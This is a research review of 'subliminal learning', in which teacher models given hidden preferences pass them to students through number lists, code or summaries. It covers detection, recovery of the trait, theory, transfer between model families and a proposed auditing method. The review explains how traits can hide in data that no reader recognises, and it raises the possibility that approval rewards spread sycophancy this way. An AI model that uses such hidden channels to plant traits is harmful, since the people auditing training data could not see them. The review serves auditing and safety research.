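OpenAI no longer offers that tuning service, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on open models with the original code. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction saying that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time. The teacher then continued a short number sequence with up to ten more numbers, 30,000 times in all. They removed every answer that was not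 a correctly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest.

The student started as the same model without the instruction, then trained on these lists. A control student trained on 10,000 lists the model generated with no instruction about animals. Any effect of training on numbers in general therefore appears in both students. El and Zou's study of competing models lacked this kind of control.

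The reproduction confirmed the effect in Qwen, where some of the changes were very large. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

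These reversals may be due to chance. The five students for each trait all trained on the same 10,000 lists, and Nief and colleagues found that drawing a new set of lists changes the result much more than changing the training seed. The results from five students are therefore closer to one independent observation than to five.

### What a reader of the numbers can find

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe the patterns as invisible to human inspection, but the tests they cite from the original study used language models as readers. Cloud and colleagues asked an outside model to judge the lists and, separately, put them in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither approach identified the trait.

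Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested a stronger reader. They gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the lists and asked it to propose the instruction behind them. It could revise its proposals over many rounds, using a score for how well each one predicted the numbers, but it also failed to name the animal in all 20 runs. For a teacher with a preference for cats, one proposal described a strict solver of number puzzles.

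Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists. It ranked a random teacher list above a random control list 53% of the time, and they concluded that the two sets are not meaningfully separable. That is true of single lists but may not be true of large collections. If they tested the classifier on 6,000 lists of each kind, chance would rarely move the result more than one point from 50%. If the three-point advantage is real, averaging the classifier's scores over batches of 1,000 lists would rank the two sources correctly about 99% of the time, assuming independent lists and roughly normal scores.

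A statistician with enough lists could probably show that the generators differ. But the difference would be something like a slight excess of certain numbers, and nothing in those numbers refers to pandas. Adding more readers would not help identify the preference, because none of them knows how this particular model connects numbers to animals.

### The model as its own decoder

That connection is in the model's weights, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts used it to recover the trait. Their method relies on a simple fact about prediction. If a model wrote the lists under a hidden instruction s*, then its average prediction error under any other instruction s is

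error(s) = constant + KL(lists under s* ‖ lists under s)

The KL term is zero for the true instruction and positive for any instruction that would produce different lists, so the true instruction predicts the numbers best. Because nobody can try every possible instruction, the researchers trained a string of 128 artificial tokens to predict the numbers as well as possible, put it where the instruction would go, and asked the model to repeat its instructions. They built the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predicted the lists. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

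Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why training on the lists works. It applies when the teacher and student start from the same weights. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) states it, one sufficiently small training step on text the teacher generates, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

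The argument is short if the student minimizes squared error. Suppose a small training step on owls changes the teacher's weights by T. On a number prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J × T, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A step of size η toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

S = η × Jᵀ × J × T

The product of the two changes is then

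T · S = η × |J × T|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the owl training changed the teacher's numbers. If T was a step in the direction that raises the owl preference fastest, this product is also proportional to the change in the student's owl preference, so that preference rises too.

A model with just two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Let both weights start at 0, let the owl preference be a, and let the number output be a + b. Owl training moves the teacher to a = 1, so its number output becomes 1. Training the student to match that output by gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.5, so its owl preference becomes 0.5. If the student were a different model whose owl preference was b − a, the same training would produce the same number output but no owl preference.

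The theorem does not strictly cover the main experiment, because an instruction leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so T is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and that training on the numbers builds a similar direction into the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost all of the effect disappeared. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the direction could not make the original model prefer the animal, and the preference did not transfer to the student either.

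### Which models can pass on a preference

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that a shared starting point is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with families of small open models whose initial weights, pretraining text and order of training data they could vary separately. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

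| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
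| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these counts were far higher than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared starting point. But transfer between different models was usually tiny, and the last column makes it look larger because it leaves out the students that did not beat the controls. In OLMo, sharing the initial weights gave no advantage once the pretraining text differed. Transfer works best when the teacher and student are the same finished model. The strongest results between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general use of language got worse.

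### Which tokens carry the preference

One early explanation was that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that this entanglement contributes to the effect in number sequences but is not the main cause. Another explanation is that the effect comes from divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Hiding these tokens from the student during training removes most of the effect.

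In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each token in the lists contributed to the student's preference. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a teacher that preferred dogs, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates had the same effect as training on all tokens. For elephants, the estimates were much worse at separating the important tokens from the rest. Divergence tokens were usually a better guide, but finding them requires extra teachers with other preferences, and an auditor with only the lists would not have those.

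The order of the numbers also matters, more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher used each number to begin a list. The resulting lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's lists, which removed most of the effect.

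Other kinds of text can carry a preference too. Egan and colleagues transmitted animal preferences through ten tasks, including code and summaries of news stories. Students trained on a whale-loving teacher's summaries expressed a preference for whales in nearly 100% of answers, while a giraffe-loving teacher's summaries had no effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased text as faithfully as possible, and two of five preferences transferred strongly. The researchers inspected flagged samples by hand but did not have people check the paraphrases more generally, and could not fully rule out subtle differences in meaning.

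### How easily the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with LoRA and varied the rank of the added weights, which limits how complex the change can be. Students chose wolves 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standard opening text that tells the model it is Qwen. When they removed that text for the test, the rank-32 student chose wolves only 12.9% of the time. They found no effect after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

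That conclusion now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues produced transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. With a much higher learning rate, they also produced it using plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not work. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Many reported failures may therefore be due to training settings rather than a lack of information in the numbers. Hu and colleagues also recovered the teacher's trait from lists that had no effect on a student.

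### A trained copy as a measuring instrument

The standard experiment compares two generators, one with a preference for owls and one without, by comparing students trained on their outputs. An auditor could do the same with two generators whose differences are unknown. Both generators would answer the same prompts, and the auditor would train copies of one starting model on each set of answers. Any systematic difference between the two groups of copies would have to come from the answers. The comparison could therefore reveal a difference that reading the answers would miss. This method is inferred from these experiments and is not yet established.

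Egan and colleagues come closest to it. They take one teacher's outputs on several tasks, train a separate copy on each task's outputs, and record how each copy's weights changed. The teacher's preference should change all the copies similarly, while the skills they learn differ from task to task. For each direction of change, their method in effect divides the average change by its variance. Suppose the copies move along the preference direction by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and along a skill direction by 5, with a standard deviation of 4. The skill change is larger on average, but its ratio is only 5/16 = 0.31, compared with 1/0.04 = 25 for the preference.

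When the researchers pushed a copy far along the direction they had found, it mentioned the teacher's animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could notice this without already suspecting a preference for animals. But the researchers knew which animal to count, and they gave the teacher the same instruction in every task, so its preference was unusually consistent.

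A copy is unnecessary for the owl teacher, since anyone could ask the teacher for its favourite animal. A copy is more useful when the auditor has only a file of outputs, or when the generator produces nothing but code or numbers. The copy inherits the trait and can answer questions, but the auditor still has to identify the trait, for instance with the output searches used on released models. The copy may also acquire related traits. Nief and colleagues' wolf students often chose wolverines, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer among 30 traits falls into clusters.

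The starting model must be closely related to both generators, ideally the base from which both were tuned. Copies of an unrelated model would probably show little, so outsiders could rarely use this method on commercial products. With access to a generator's token probabilities, they might be able to use less closely related models. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. But if the two generators share a vocabulary, comparing their logits directly would be simpler.

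Training the copies also takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, and the auditor would need several independent sets from each generator because results vary widely between sets. Finding no difference would be weak evidence that the generators share the same preferences unless the auditor had first planted a known preference in a generator and checked that the copies acquired it.

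In all these studies, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher its preference by prompting it, fine-tuning it or altering its internal activity. The studies show that outputs can carry attributes that no reader recognizes, but they don't show that ordinary rewards produce such attributes. Under the formula for ideal tuning, a reward that scores all number lists equally leaves their probabilities unchanged, so it would not produce these attributes. Real training can still change the lists, because the model uses the same weights to answer every prompt.

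Researchers could test whether number lists carry the effects of an ordinary reward by tuning one model to maximize human approval and another on the same scores shuffled among the answers. Both models would write number lists, and separate copies of the base model would train on each set. If the copies trained on the approval-tuned model's lists agreed with mistaken users more often than the other copies did, across several training runs and sets of lists, then the lists would have passed on an effect of the approval reward despite having nothing to do with approval.
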